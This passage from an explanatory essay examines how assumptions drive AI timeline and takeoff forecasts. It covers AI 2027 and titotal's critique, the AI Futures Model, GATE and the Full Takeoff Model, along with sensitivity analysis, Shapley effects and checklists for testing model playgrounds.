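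Tadepalli treats his inputs as independent because they come from unrelated data sources. Independence seems doubtful for efficiency progress and the software share, since both depend on how fast algorithms improve. He calculates the software share as g/(g + 1.50), where g is the growth rate of algorithmic progress and 1.50 is the growth rate of training compute. A share of 0.31 implies that g is only 0.67. A draw that combines this share with efficiency progress of 2.02 therefore has slow algorithmic progress in one input and fast progress in the other. The two inputs measure progress differently, so the combination is possible, but it is probably less common than independent draws make it.

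The best solution is to draw algorithmic progress once and calculate both inputs from it, adding some independent error to each. The two requirements would then hold or fail together slightly more often. If each requirement still held as often as before, the share of explosions would rise above 49%, but it couldn't exceed 56%, the share of draws in which the efficiency requirement holds. Rerunning the simulation with a few plausible correlations would show whether the ranking of inputs changes.

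Some correlated inputs have no common cause that a modeller can sample. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) reviews several other solutions. One is to treat correlated inputs as a group and report a single sensitivity index for the group, though this index doesn't measure each input's separate contribution. Grouping would suit the Full Takeoff Model, where the training requirement and the gap are dependent because Davidson excluded impossible combinations of them.

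Another solution is to report two sets of indices for each input, one that includes the effect of its correlations and one that excludes it. In the example with two correlated inputs, these would be 0.75 and 0.25. The difference is the part of an input's apparent importance that it shares with the other input.

The third solution, Shapley effects, comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. The modeller considers every order in which someone could learn the inputs' values, records how much of the variance each input removes in each order, and averages the results. In the example, an input removes 0.75 of the variance if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second, so each gets 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and add up to 1. Six inputs can be put in 720 orders, and larger models have far too many orders to calculate, so modellers use a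 random sample.

Shapley effects can be above zero for an input that the equations never use. If an output depends on only one input, and a second input has a correlation of 0.5 with that input, the second still has a Shapley effect of 0.125. This is reasonable for someone deciding what to measure, because measuring the second input reveals something about the first. But a modeller who wants to know which inputs the code responds to should change them directly.

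## Changing the model instead of its inputs: AI 2027 and its successor

A sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions that the code treats as inputs. Testing the others requires changing the model itself. *AI 2027* did this when it replaced its first model, published in April 2025, with a new one that December. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. An outside critic had also analyzed the first model's code in detail before it was replaced, so there is unusually good evidence about which assumptions produced its dates.

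### The AI 2027 time-horizon model

The simpler of the two AI 2027 timeline methods extends METR's trend in time horizons.

1. Start in early 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success and a median doubling time of 4.5 months.
2. Extend the trend to the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years of work and Nikola Jurkovic's was 1.5 months.
3. Add a few months for the system to become fast and cheap enough.
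4. Shorten the total to allow for help from AI. In Lifland's median case, AI speeds up algorithmic research 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold when the superhuman coder arrives.

The trend in step 2 can be exponential, or each doubling can take 10% less time than the one before. The table shows how many months step 2 takes in each case, counting a year as 2,000 working hours.

| Growth of the time horizon | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work |
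|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 | 73 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |

Switching to the faster form shortens the timeline by 16 months if the required horizon is short and 36 months if it is long. With Lifland's other median inputs, the exponential form gives September 2028 and the faster form gives January 2027. The gap is only 20 months because step 4 shortens both timelines by the same proportion.

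### titotal's critique

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a critique of the model and its code. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, all the doublings together take ten times as long as the first. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. A Reddit user had already shown how odd this can look by lowering the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which left the most likely arrival date at mid-2026 and gave a median of 2035.

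Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings. Those doublings take over 13 years on the exponential trend, but on the faster trend they add only 8 months to the time needed to reach Lifland's 10-year horizon. The original simulation also kept the 15 minutes and the 10% fixed, so its random draws couldn't show how much the results depended on them.

titotal then ran the model backwards. For 2022 it gave a research speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean that AI was slowing research down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

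In another test, titotal fitted the faster-than-exponential curve to METR's 11 data points, then fitted a second accelerating curve that also has three adjustable parameters. The two fit almost equally well, but by 2030 the horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second.

The forecasters preferred their other method, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. They put that score at about 1.5 and fitted an S-curve to past AI scores to see when AI would reach it. An S-curve needs an upper limit, which they set at 2.0, and they reported that limits from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. All of these limits are above 1.5, and titotal points out that with a limit of 1.4, AI would never match the best human. The forecasters entered their own estimates of the date into the simulation instead of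 using the fitted curve directly. The curve's 80% range ran from early 2026 to early 2027. Lifland's was much wider, from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's was slightly wider but earlier, from August 2025 to November 2026.

### The forecasters' reply

In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo conceded that the backward run had exposed a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain from AI, which is the speed-up minus 1. The gain rises from 0.1 to 7.5, so halfway to a superhuman coder the speed-up should be √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1, or 1.87. The code interpolated the speed-up itself, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06, so the model overstated how much AI helps early on.

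Fixing the bug delayed Lifland's median for the superhuman coder by about 9 months. The median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 as a result of all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, plus a few of the forecasters' own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

They rejected the nanosecond test because it lowers the starting horizon without changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI systems improve, a far less capable system should have a far longer doubling time. When the 10% rule is applied backwards, a system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling and 160 years to reach 15 minutes. This is a fair answer, since the two inputs describe one curve and changing only one of them makes little sense. But it assumes that doublings get easier, and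 includes no reason for choosing 10%.

They give two arguments for the faster trend. The first is that an AI system that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, and reaching infinity with finite effective compute requires growth that is eventually faster than exponential. The second is that going from a horizon of one minute to two mostly takes specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 depends more on planning and correcting mistakes, which Lifland expects to carry over better from one task to another.

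Because of these arguments, they would now give faster-than-exponential growth a higher probability than the original 45%. But neither argument shows when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition is that it becomes substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his estimates implied for the model, he found the 10% rule too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones.

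Past data only weakly support the faster trend. With the bug fixed, the faster trend fits past time horizons much better and the exponential fits them worse. The forecasters attribute this to luck, since they hadn't checked the model against past data before publishing it.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The new model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses the time-horizon trend only to set a target for the effective compute needed to reach an "automated coder". This is an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The milestone is a little easier to reach than the superhuman coder because its efficiency requirement is weaker. The model then repeats five steps.

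1. **Coding automation.** The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105% by default, so it crosses 100% at a definite point. Different tasks are hard to substitute for each other (σ is about 0.33), and doubling all coding labour yields only about 1.4 times as much useful work.
2. **Experiment throughput.** Coding labour and experiment compute combine in the constant-elasticity formula, with σ at about 0.87.
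3. **Research taste.** Here taste includes skill at learning from experiments as well as choosing them. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile gets about 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AI systems replace the researchers they surpass.
4. **Software progress.** Throughput multiplied by taste gives research effort, R. Software efficiency then grows as Ȧ = R · A^(1−β), so improvements get harder to find.
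5. **Effective compute.** Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, which feeds back into coding automation and research taste.

In step 2, Lifland avoided σ = 1 because it would let unlimited compute produce infinitely fast progress with fixed labour. Thomas Kwa, who used σ = 1 in his simpler model for METR, finds that less implausible than Lifland does. He adds that the choice has little effect on the results, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the relevant period.

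### Acceleration from taste alone

Once AI does all the coding, extra coding labour helps less and less because experiment compute is scarce, but better research taste still gets more out of each experiment. The modellers therefore ask whether improving taste could keep progress accelerating with coding labour and compute held fixed.

Suppose taste doubles m times when effective compute doubles once. Taste is then proportional to A^m, and step 4 becomes

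Ȧ = k · A^(1+m−β)

Growth accelerates if m is greater than β. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity, though the model's limit on intelligence eventually stops the growth.

At the median inputs, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so taste alone is not enough to make each doubling of research speed faster than the last. Each doubling takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, or about 20% longer. Research speed doubles only when software efficiency rises about 16-fold, so each doubling of software efficiency takes only about 5% longer than the last.

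Taste alone makes growth accelerate in 38% of simulations. In 17%, growth accelerates at least as strongly as in the AI 2027 takeoff model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. That 0.7 figure came largely from a guess about how long human researchers would need to get from a superhuman coder to an AI researcher as good as the best person. For the new model, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI systems have moved through the human range on other measures. This is better evidence than a guess, though taste may not improve at the same rate as other skills.

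A run without a taste-only singularity can still have a fast takeoff, because the company keeps adding compute and gets a little help from coding automation. Kwa reports that the median run takes about five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. Lifland's version gives a 26% chance that this takes less than a year and a 43% chance of less than three. He raises these to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips.

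### Where the five years came from

The forecasters attributed the five-year delay in the superhuman coder to four groups of changes.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates for various inputs, mostly about time horizons | about 1 year |
| Less help from AI before the superhuman coder | about 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experiment compute included in the model | about 1 year |

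The comparison starts from January 2027, the date the old model gives when time horizons grow faster than exponentially, because they also grow that way under the new model's median inputs. The delay is 3.25 years if measured from the old model's exponential version.

The two-year entry has two causes. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. In the new model, improvements get harder to find, so the extra growth fades and leaves software at a higher level. AI systems less capable than a superhuman coder also give less help in the new model. About half of that reduction comes from fixing the interpolation bug and half from a more cautious choice of interpolation.

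About three years of the five-year shift came from changes to equations and code. A global sensitivity analysis of the old model would have missed most of their effect, because the model had no input for diminishing returns or experiment compute. Only about 0.6 years came from data showing that time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the old median inputs implied. In the Full Takeoff Model, by contrast, correcting some of the inputs is enough to bring the median date for transformative AI forward from around 2040 to around 2030, according to Kokotajlo.

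Several newspapers then made the change look larger than it was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists articles in the Guardian, the Washington Post and elsewhere that compared the old model's most likely year with the new model's median. In a skewed distribution, the most likely year and the median can be years apart even if the forecast hasn't changed. The articles also implied that the dates on the model's website were Kokotajlo's view, but the site used Lifland's inputs by default.

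### The inputs that matter most

Kwa wrote a summary of the AI Futures Model after discussing it with its developers. He lists three inputs that strongly affect the date of the automated coder:

- how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets
- the current doubling time
- the time horizon that an automated coder needs

The first is the one Kwa found could move the date from 2028 to 2049. For the time from an automated coder to superintelligence, he singles out how fast AI taste improves with effective compute. Several others can stretch that period beyond six and a half years, including the gap between median and top researchers and the slowdown from having a tenth of the experiment compute. Another is how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, which matters mostly because its 90% interval is so wide, from 2 to 201 times today's speed.

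Inputs that directly affect only when the automated coder arrives can also change how long the takeoff lasts. If the coder arrives later, compute is growing more slowly by then, so getting from there to superintelligence takes longer.

Kokotajlo tested the form of the trend with his own inputs. Making it purely exponential delays the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If he also shortens the doubling time to about four months, to match the recent pace, the date moves back to 2030, which cancels most of the delay. But the recent speed-up may be temporary, which is a reason to doubt both the four-month doubling time and the 2030 date. Kokotajlo suspects the speed-up comes from companies rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, which they can't keep doing at the same pace.

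He also doubts that the other inputs should stay fixed in this test. If the trend is exponential, no AI system ever outperforms people on tasks of every length. Someone who believes that such a system will exist, but still wants to use an exponential trend, must define time horizon differently, so the horizon required for an automated coder would have to change too.

### The updates of 2026

In April 2026 the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time of METR's trend at 4 to 4.5 months, down from Lifland's December median of 5.5 months. If the trend is exponential and nothing else changes, the shorter doubling time cuts the time needed to reach any given horizon by about 18 to 27%.

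In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Brendan Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two new ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder. They prefer the one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. A simple version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially and needs only three inputs. Kokotajlo's medians are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

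The next table changes one of these inputs at a time, using alternative values that the update mentions.

| Input changed | Value | Months to an automated coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 21 |
| Uplift today | 1.04, the low end of a METR study | 44 |
| Uplift today | 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 |
| Doubling time | 3.5 months, from Anthropic surveys after an adjustment | 15 |
| Uplift of an automated coder | 32, from the full model | 25 |

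The requirement for an automated coder now matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than 4 months, whereas moving from Jurkovic's required time horizon to Lifland's added 28 months on the exponential trend. Most of the uncertainty is now about today's uplift, which researchers can measure, though not yet well. METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo suspects that Anthropic's staff overestimate their gains.

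The other new method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, which made him slightly more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied. The three methods share the rest of the model and one person's judgement, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

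Two further changes affect the takeoff in opposite directions. The model used to apply software improvements without allowing time to train a new system. It now simulates the leading company's training run, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Lifland also raised two estimates of research taste after seeing a forthcoming evaluation. His estimate of how much taste improves with effective compute rose from 2.1 to 2.3, and his estimate of top researchers' advantage over the median rose from 3.7 to 4. Together these raise m by about 16%. If the other December medians still applied, each doubling of research speed would take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20% longer.

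Overall, the August forecasts were slightly earlier than those from April. The forecasters also compared events with the original *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress had been roughly 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described. If progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this. The August dates assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been unclear about this, so part of any difference from them may come from a change in what was being forecast.

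### Decomposing a change between two versions

The same kind of breakdown is possible for any two versions of a model if the code for both is available.

1. Choose one output and define it identically in both versions. Use the same milestone, the same forecaster's inputs and the same statistic, such as the median.
2. Run both versions and check that they reproduce the published results.
3. List every difference between them, with separate entries for bug fixes, new data, revised guesses and new equations. Group together any changes that make no sense apart.
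4. Starting from the old version, make the changes one after another, and record how far the output moves each time. The last run should match the new version.
5. Repeat the process in a different order.

Step 5 matters because the size of each share can depend heavily on the order in which the assumptions are changed. In the first table in this section, changing the required horizon from 1.5 months to 10 years and the trend from the faster one to the exponential one delays reaching the horizon by 44 months, from 29 to 73.

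| Order of changes | Delay from the longer horizon | Delay from the exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon first | 8 months | 36 months |
| Trend first | 28 months | 16 months |

Most of the delay appears to come from the trend in the first order and from the horizon in the second. Averaging the two orders, as with Shapley effects, attributes 18 months to the horizon and 26 to the trend. The four groups of changes behind the five-year delay could be applied in 24 orders, but covering all of them would take only 16 versions of the model.

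## Testing assumptions in an interactive model

Comparing two versions of a model in this way requires the code for both. The Full Takeoff Model, GATE and the AI Futures Model also have playgrounds, which are public web pages where anyone can test at least some of the assumptions without programming, by changing the model's inputs and seeing the new results.

### Three playgrounds compared

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE | AI Futures Model |
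|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs readers can change | Training requirement, gap between 20% and 100% automation, returns to research and others | Substitution between AI and human work, returns to research, cost of rapid investment, limits on chips, compute needed for full automation | Five main sliders for the most influential inputs, with more under an advanced heading |
| Equations that stay fixed | Three constant-elasticity formulas, for goods, hardware research and software research | A planner who maximises consumption, and a fixed list of tasks | Equations for coding, experiments, research taste and software progress |
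| Uncertainty | Separate reports based on 10,000 draws | An optional add-on that makes investors uncertain | Forecasters' own distributions and a basic sensitivity analysis |
| Source of the defaults | Davidson's best guesses | Epoch AI's estimates, with reasons | Lifland's estimates, some from data and the rest from intuition |

The Full Takeoff Model's reports cover uncertainty better than its playground does. Besides the main Monte Carlo analysis, Epoch AI provides another that assumes lower training requirements, as well as a side-by-side comparison of several scenarios. But the Monte Carlo reports use Davidson's distributions, so they don't cover a reader's own settings.

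GATE's uncertainty add-on makes the model's planner unsure how much compute automation requires, and the planner learns more as events unfold. The add-on shows how investment changes when investors are uncertain. Readers can easily mistake this for the range of results implied by their own doubts about the inputs, which the add-on doesn't show.

Sliders can't remove some differences between the models. GATE's planner divides compute between training and running AI systems in whatever way is best for consumption. The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages of compute to training, experiments and automated coders. When a reader asked why it didn't use the best split, one of its developers replied that the team had wanted more time to look into this, and that "best" was hard to define. For example, a company that only wanted to maximize its effective compute by the end of the year would put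 all its compute into experiments first, then into training.

### How GATE works

In GATE, investment in chips and research increases effective compute. More compute for training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and more compute for running AI systems adds digital workers to the tasks AI can already do. Both raise economic output, and the planner reinvests part of that output in AI.

The other two models calculate each step from the one before. GATE instead searches for the planner's best investment plan over the whole period. By default the planner knows the future, so investment can come long before AI earns any money. Epoch AI reports that spending on compute may exceed 10% of world output in the model, about 50 times its level when GATE came out.

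The substitution input sets how easily AI and human work replace each other, and the full-automation input sets how much effective compute AI needs to do every task. Raising the full-automation input may delay automation because the economy needs more compute and the planner has less reason to invest early. Readers can also choose whether people whose tasks AI takes over all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the workforce for good. *GATE* leaves the cases in between for later work.

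Epoch AI considers GATE's broad patterns more reliable than its numbers, and says the playground's results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions. One pattern it reports as robust is that the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks even if returns to hardware and software research are modest.

Epoch AI also tested whether rapid economic growth survives less favourable assumptions. It turned on three add-ons at once: uncertain investors, investors who ignore the wider benefits of research, and workers who can't move to other tasks. World output in the model still grew by 12% a year once AI had automated 40% of tasks, and growth became explosive around full automation. The 12% figure is probably more useful, because GATE's developers expect the model to predict poorly near full automation. For example, it stops all training once AI can do every human task,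 although real companies might train systems to do things people can't.

The model's exact dates and growth rates are less reliable. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which amazed the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. A reader who shares their doubts could switch on the add-ons one by one to see how much each lowers that figure.

The add-ons don't change the model's other assumptions. One critic points out that GATE in effect has a single consumer good. In past waves of automation, the goods that machines made cheaply took up a shrinking share of spending, and slower-growing sectors such as personal services came to matter more. A model with only one good can't show this shift. The GATE paper lists its simple treatment of demand among its limitations, but readers would have to rewrite the model to test that assumption.

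GATE can also give wrong answers because its search for the best plan sometimes fails. Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result changes a lot. A large change doesn't prove that the search failed, because a model can have a real threshold. But if the results jump back and forth as an input rises in small steps, a failed search is the more likely cause.

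### Finding out why a slider matters

Soon after the AI Futures Model came out, a reader noticed that moving one slider from 0.90 to 1.00 lengthened the takeoff, measured from automated coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than 4. The slider sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. At 0.90 each doubling is 10% easier, and at 1.00 they are all equally hard, which makes the trend exponential. The effect was unexpected because time horizons only set the model's compute target for an automated coder, so the slider seemed relevant only to the period before the coder arrives.

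One of the modellers guessed that the later start was responsible. Compute grows more slowly at later dates in the model, so a takeoff that begins later gets less new compute. If so, using a different input to delay the coder by the same amount should give a takeoff of the same length. The modeller tested this with several combinations.

| Settings changed | Automated coder | Superintelligence | Takeoff |
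|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling difficulty at 0.99 | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Current doubling time at 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Required time horizon at its maximum, doubling difficulty at 0.95 | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
| As in the row above, with current doubling time at 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

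The first two runs change different inputs, but their takeoffs start within a month of each other and last equally long. The modeller concluded that these inputs affect the takeoff's length only by changing when it starts.

Kwa's simpler model for METR has roughly the same compute schedule as the AI Futures Model after 2030, with growth falling steadily from 2-fold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. On that schedule, compute grows about 15-fold in the four years from 2030, but only about 8-fold in the four years from 2040.

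The modeller then realised another explanation was possible. If an automated coder needs more effective compute, the curve for coding automation becomes less steep as well as reaching 100% later. Each increase in effective compute then automates less coding, which could also affect the takeoff. The modeller guessed that slower compute growth mattered more but hadn't checked.

We can't tell from the matched runs whether slower compute growth fully explains the longer takeoff, because runs that reach the automated coder at the same date also need about the same effective compute. A modeller could test this by making compute grow at the same rate every year and moving the slider again. If the takeoff still got longer, slower compute growth couldn't be the whole explanation.

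The same method works for other sliders:

1. Guess which intermediate result the slider acts through, such as the start date.
2. Find a different input that also changes that intermediate result.
3. Adjust the second input until the intermediate result matches.
4. Compare the final outputs. If they differ, the slider also acts in some other way. If they agree, look for anything else that the matched runs have in common before settling on a cause.

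Another reader set the doubling difficulty to 1 and found that the automated coder arrived in 2042, compared with 2034 on Kokotajlo's inputs. The eight-year difference comes from the other inputs, so "an exponential trend gives 2042" is incomplete without saying whose estimates the reader used for those inputs.

Anyone who repeats these tests may get different dates, because the AI Futures Project has since changed the model.

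### Strengths and weaknesses

A playground can help people express a vague disagreement as differences in specific parameters. One forecaster who expected faster progress than Davidson did explained why by listing changes to Davidson's best-guess settings. They lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, and suggested raising the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5 and cutting the gap from 10,000 to 100. Other readers could then enter these numbers and argue about each one separately.

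Playgrounds also help reveal odd behaviour in a model. A critic of the Full Takeoff Model raised the compute needed for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and widened the gap between 20% and full automation from 4 to 7 orders of magnitude, which kept the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32 FLOP. Making only the hardest tasks harder shouldn't bring early automation forward, but the point at which investors wake up to AI, set at 6% automation, came about 2.5 years sooner.

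The critic found the reason in the code. The model stretches a single curve over all levels of automation, so widening the gap above 20% also widens it below 20%. In this example, the requirement for 5% automation falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 FLOP, or about 12-fold. When the critic tied the lower levels to the 20% requirement instead, the wake-up date no longer changed.

The curve also affects the date of full automation. The critic imagined a technique that takes AI from 20% to 100% automation with almost no extra compute, so that both levels require about 10^32 FLOP. This brings full automation forward by a little over a year in the original model and by 3.4 years in the edited one. The problem was visible in the playground, but the critic had to read and edit the code to find the cause and measure its effect.

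A playground can also have limits that users don't easily see. In the AI Futures Model, if only research taste is improving, each doubling of research speed must take at least half as long as the previous one, whatever the settings, because β/m can't be negative. That still allows a very fast takeoff, but the sliders can't represent an even sharper acceleration.

People exploring a model by hand usually change one input at a time, because testing combinations takes so long. The AI Futures page took about a second per run because it did the calculation on a remote server. At that speed, testing every pair of the model's 33 inputs at low and high values takes 2,112 runs, or 35 minutes, not counting the time to move the sliders. A global sensitivity analysis with 1,000 samples per table would take nearly ten hours. Testing all pairs of the five main sliders takes only 40 runs.

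The reader who noticed the longer takeoff also found the number of inputs "a bit overwhelming" and felt forced to trust whoever had estimated them. The page kept many equations in drop-down sections, and the reader couldn't find a full list. The developers said readers disagree widely about the best layout. They had already put the most influential inputs first and added checkboxes for switching off some features.

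Default values probably influence readers too, since most people won't have an opinion on dozens of inputs. There is little evidence on how people use these playgrounds, beyond comments from a few readers who already knew the subject well. But newspapers attributed Lifland's defaults to Kokotajlo, so readers may not notice whose estimates they are looking at. A 2023 survey gives indirect evidence that presentation matters: AI researchers' median date for human-level AI was 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. An experiment could give people the same playground with different defaults and compare their later forecasts.

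### A checklist for one hour

1. Record the defaults (5 minutes). Write down the date, the model version, whose estimates it uses and how it defines each milestone. Save the starting values and results so that you can return to them.

2. Choose one claim to test (5 minutes). "The automated coder arrives before 2035" is easier to test than "takeoff is fast", because a run either supports it or doesn't.

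3. Find the values that flip the result (15 minutes). Move each main input until the claim fails, then return it to its default. Compare the value at which it failed with the published evidence. In Kwa's model, for example, slow automation alone pushes the date of 99% automation into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than about 37 times as much effective compute. Raising β to 0.9 by itself still gives 2034.

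4. Move inputs in pairs (15 minutes). Start with the inputs that came closest to flipping the result, and move both partway towards their flip values. Also move inputs together if the same cause would affect both. In the Full Takeoff Model, for example, if the gap is wide because later tasks are hard to automate, AI may also be a poor substitute for people in research. The critic who examined the model's code found that changing such linked inputs together can *delay* full automation, although widening the gap alone brings it forward.

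5. Switch components off (10 minutes). Use the checkboxes in the AI Futures Model or the add-ons in GATE. Where there is no switch, look for a value that removes the effect, such as 1 for the doubling difficulty. If the claim fails when you remove a component, check the evidence for that component next.

6. Investigate the strangest result (10 minutes). In GATE, first change the settings slightly to see whether the search for a plan has failed. In the other models, try to match an intermediate result using a different input. If you still can't explain the result, send the exact settings to the developers.

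## Judging whether a result restates its assumptions

A simulated probability restates its inputs if someone can read it off the input distributions without running the model. The common complaint that takeoff simulations only give back what the modeller put in is too broad to be useful. In one sense it is true of every model, since running a computer adds no new facts about the world, and it is also true of proofs in geometry, which people still learn from.

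### Calculating a simulated probability by hand

Tadepalli's task model is easy to check this way. It can produce an explosion only if the efficiency returns and the capability returns are both above 1. Over 200,000 draws, the efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of cases, with a median of 1.07 and a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Suppose the efficiency returns are log-normal, so that their logarithm follows a bell curve.

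1. The logarithms of 0.45 and 2.52 are −0.80 and 0.92, which are 1.72 apart.
2. A 95% interval on a bell curve is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation is 1.72/3.92, or 0.44.
3. The logarithm of the median is 0.068 and the logarithm of the threshold is 0. The median is therefore 0.068/0.44, or about 0.15, standard deviations above the threshold.
4. On a bell curve, 56% of the probability lies above a point 0.15 standard deviations below the centre.

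The 95% interval came from the simulation, but the inputs alone give the same answer. Efficiency returns are efficiency progress divided by growth in research input. On a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation is 0.40 for efficiency progress and 0.17 for growth in research input. The variances of independent inputs add, so the ratio's standard deviation is √(0.40² + 0.17²), or 0.43, and the share above 1 is again 56%.

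The same method works for the paper's other main results if we treat the capability returns as log-normal too and account for how both returns depend on growth in research input.

| Result | 200,000 draws | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 56% | 56% |
| Capability returns above 1 | 85% | 86% |
| Both above 1 (an explosion) | 49% | 49% |
| Efficiency returns lower than capability returns | 80% | 81% |

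So these percentages restate the inputs, and small choices about the inputs can change them a lot. Tadepalli's central value for efficiency progress, 0.92, is a weighted arithmetic average of four published rates. The geometric average with the same weights is 0.71, mainly because the lowest rate, 0.09, reduces a geometric average much more than an arithmetic one. Using 0.71 reduces the 56% to 33%.

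One of the paper's policy figures has the same origin. Tadepalli calculates that lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model, because that would bring his estimate of 1.07 down to 1. If the true value were 2.52, the top of his interval, the cut would have to be 60%.

Tadepalli writes that the 49% "is not the probability of an SIE" (software intelligence explosion). One reason is that nobody has estimated the substitution elasticity, so his distributions give a value of 0.1, for example, the same weight as 0.8. His data also cover mismatched periods. He measures staff growth mostly since late 2022, but his preferred estimate of efficiency progress covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

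The 49% is also conditional on the model, which leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Someone who accepts the 49% but thinks there is a 40% chance that a shortage of experiments would block any explosion should lower it to 0.6 × 49%, or 29%. The model also leaves out the possibility that AI systems will have better research judgement than people, and allowing for that would raise the estimate.

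### The case against the models

Economists have already had this argument about climate models. Their integrated assessment models link emissions to warming and warming to economic damage. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, compares two well-known results. William Nordhaus's model gave $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern's results implied more than $200.

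Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the discount rate, which sets how much less a future benefit is worth than a present one. Avoiding $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $8 today at a rate of 5%, and about $370 at 1%. Economists don't agree on the right rate, so a modeller can get almost any answer by choosing a suitable rate. Pindyck concludes that there is "hardly any need for a model" once the modeller has picked the rate.

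He makes a similar point about the *Limits to Growth* models of the 1970s, which predicted economic decline as natural resources ran out. The models amounted to a few simple claims with growth rates attached, but people trusted them partly because running them required a computer.

In the standard takeoff equation, r determines whether growth accelerates, similar to how the discount rate determines the cost of carbon. This dependence is somewhat less of a problem for takeoff models, because r is a fact about research that better data could establish, while the choice of discount rate is partly ethical and no experiment can settle it.

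Pindyck's criticism of the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost output, applies more directly. Modellers choose its form so that a few degrees of warming cost a few percent of output, but they have no data on greater warming. Suppose one modeller makes damage depend on the square of the temperature rise and another on its cube, and both set the loss at 3% for 3°C. At 7°C, the first model gives a loss of 14% and the second gives 28%. Takeoff modellers are in the same position when they choose a ceiling or extend a substitution formula to a thousand times today's research labour.

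Pindyck also argues that Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve the problem, because modellers don't know the right distributions either. In earlier work he took three plausible distributions of future warming with the same mean and variance, and found that they led to very different estimates of how much avoiding that warming is worth.

The shape of an input distribution affects some outputs of a takeoff model more than others. Tadepalli's efficiency returns are log-normal and exceed 1 in 56% of draws. If they were log-uniform, with the same centre and spread on a logarithmic scale, they would exceed 1 in 55%. But returns above 2.5, which would cause an extremely fast explosion, occur in about 2.6% of the log-normal draws and never in the log-uniform ones. Pindyck's objection is therefore strong against any estimate of how likely the extremes are, but weak against a yes-or-no result near even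 odds.

Some difficulties would remain even with better data. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argue that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because proof requires a closed system in which every component is known to be correct. A model of groundwater, for example, always relies on incomplete measurements and on assumptions about what they mean. If its predictions fail, the modeller may not be able to tell which assumption was wrong.

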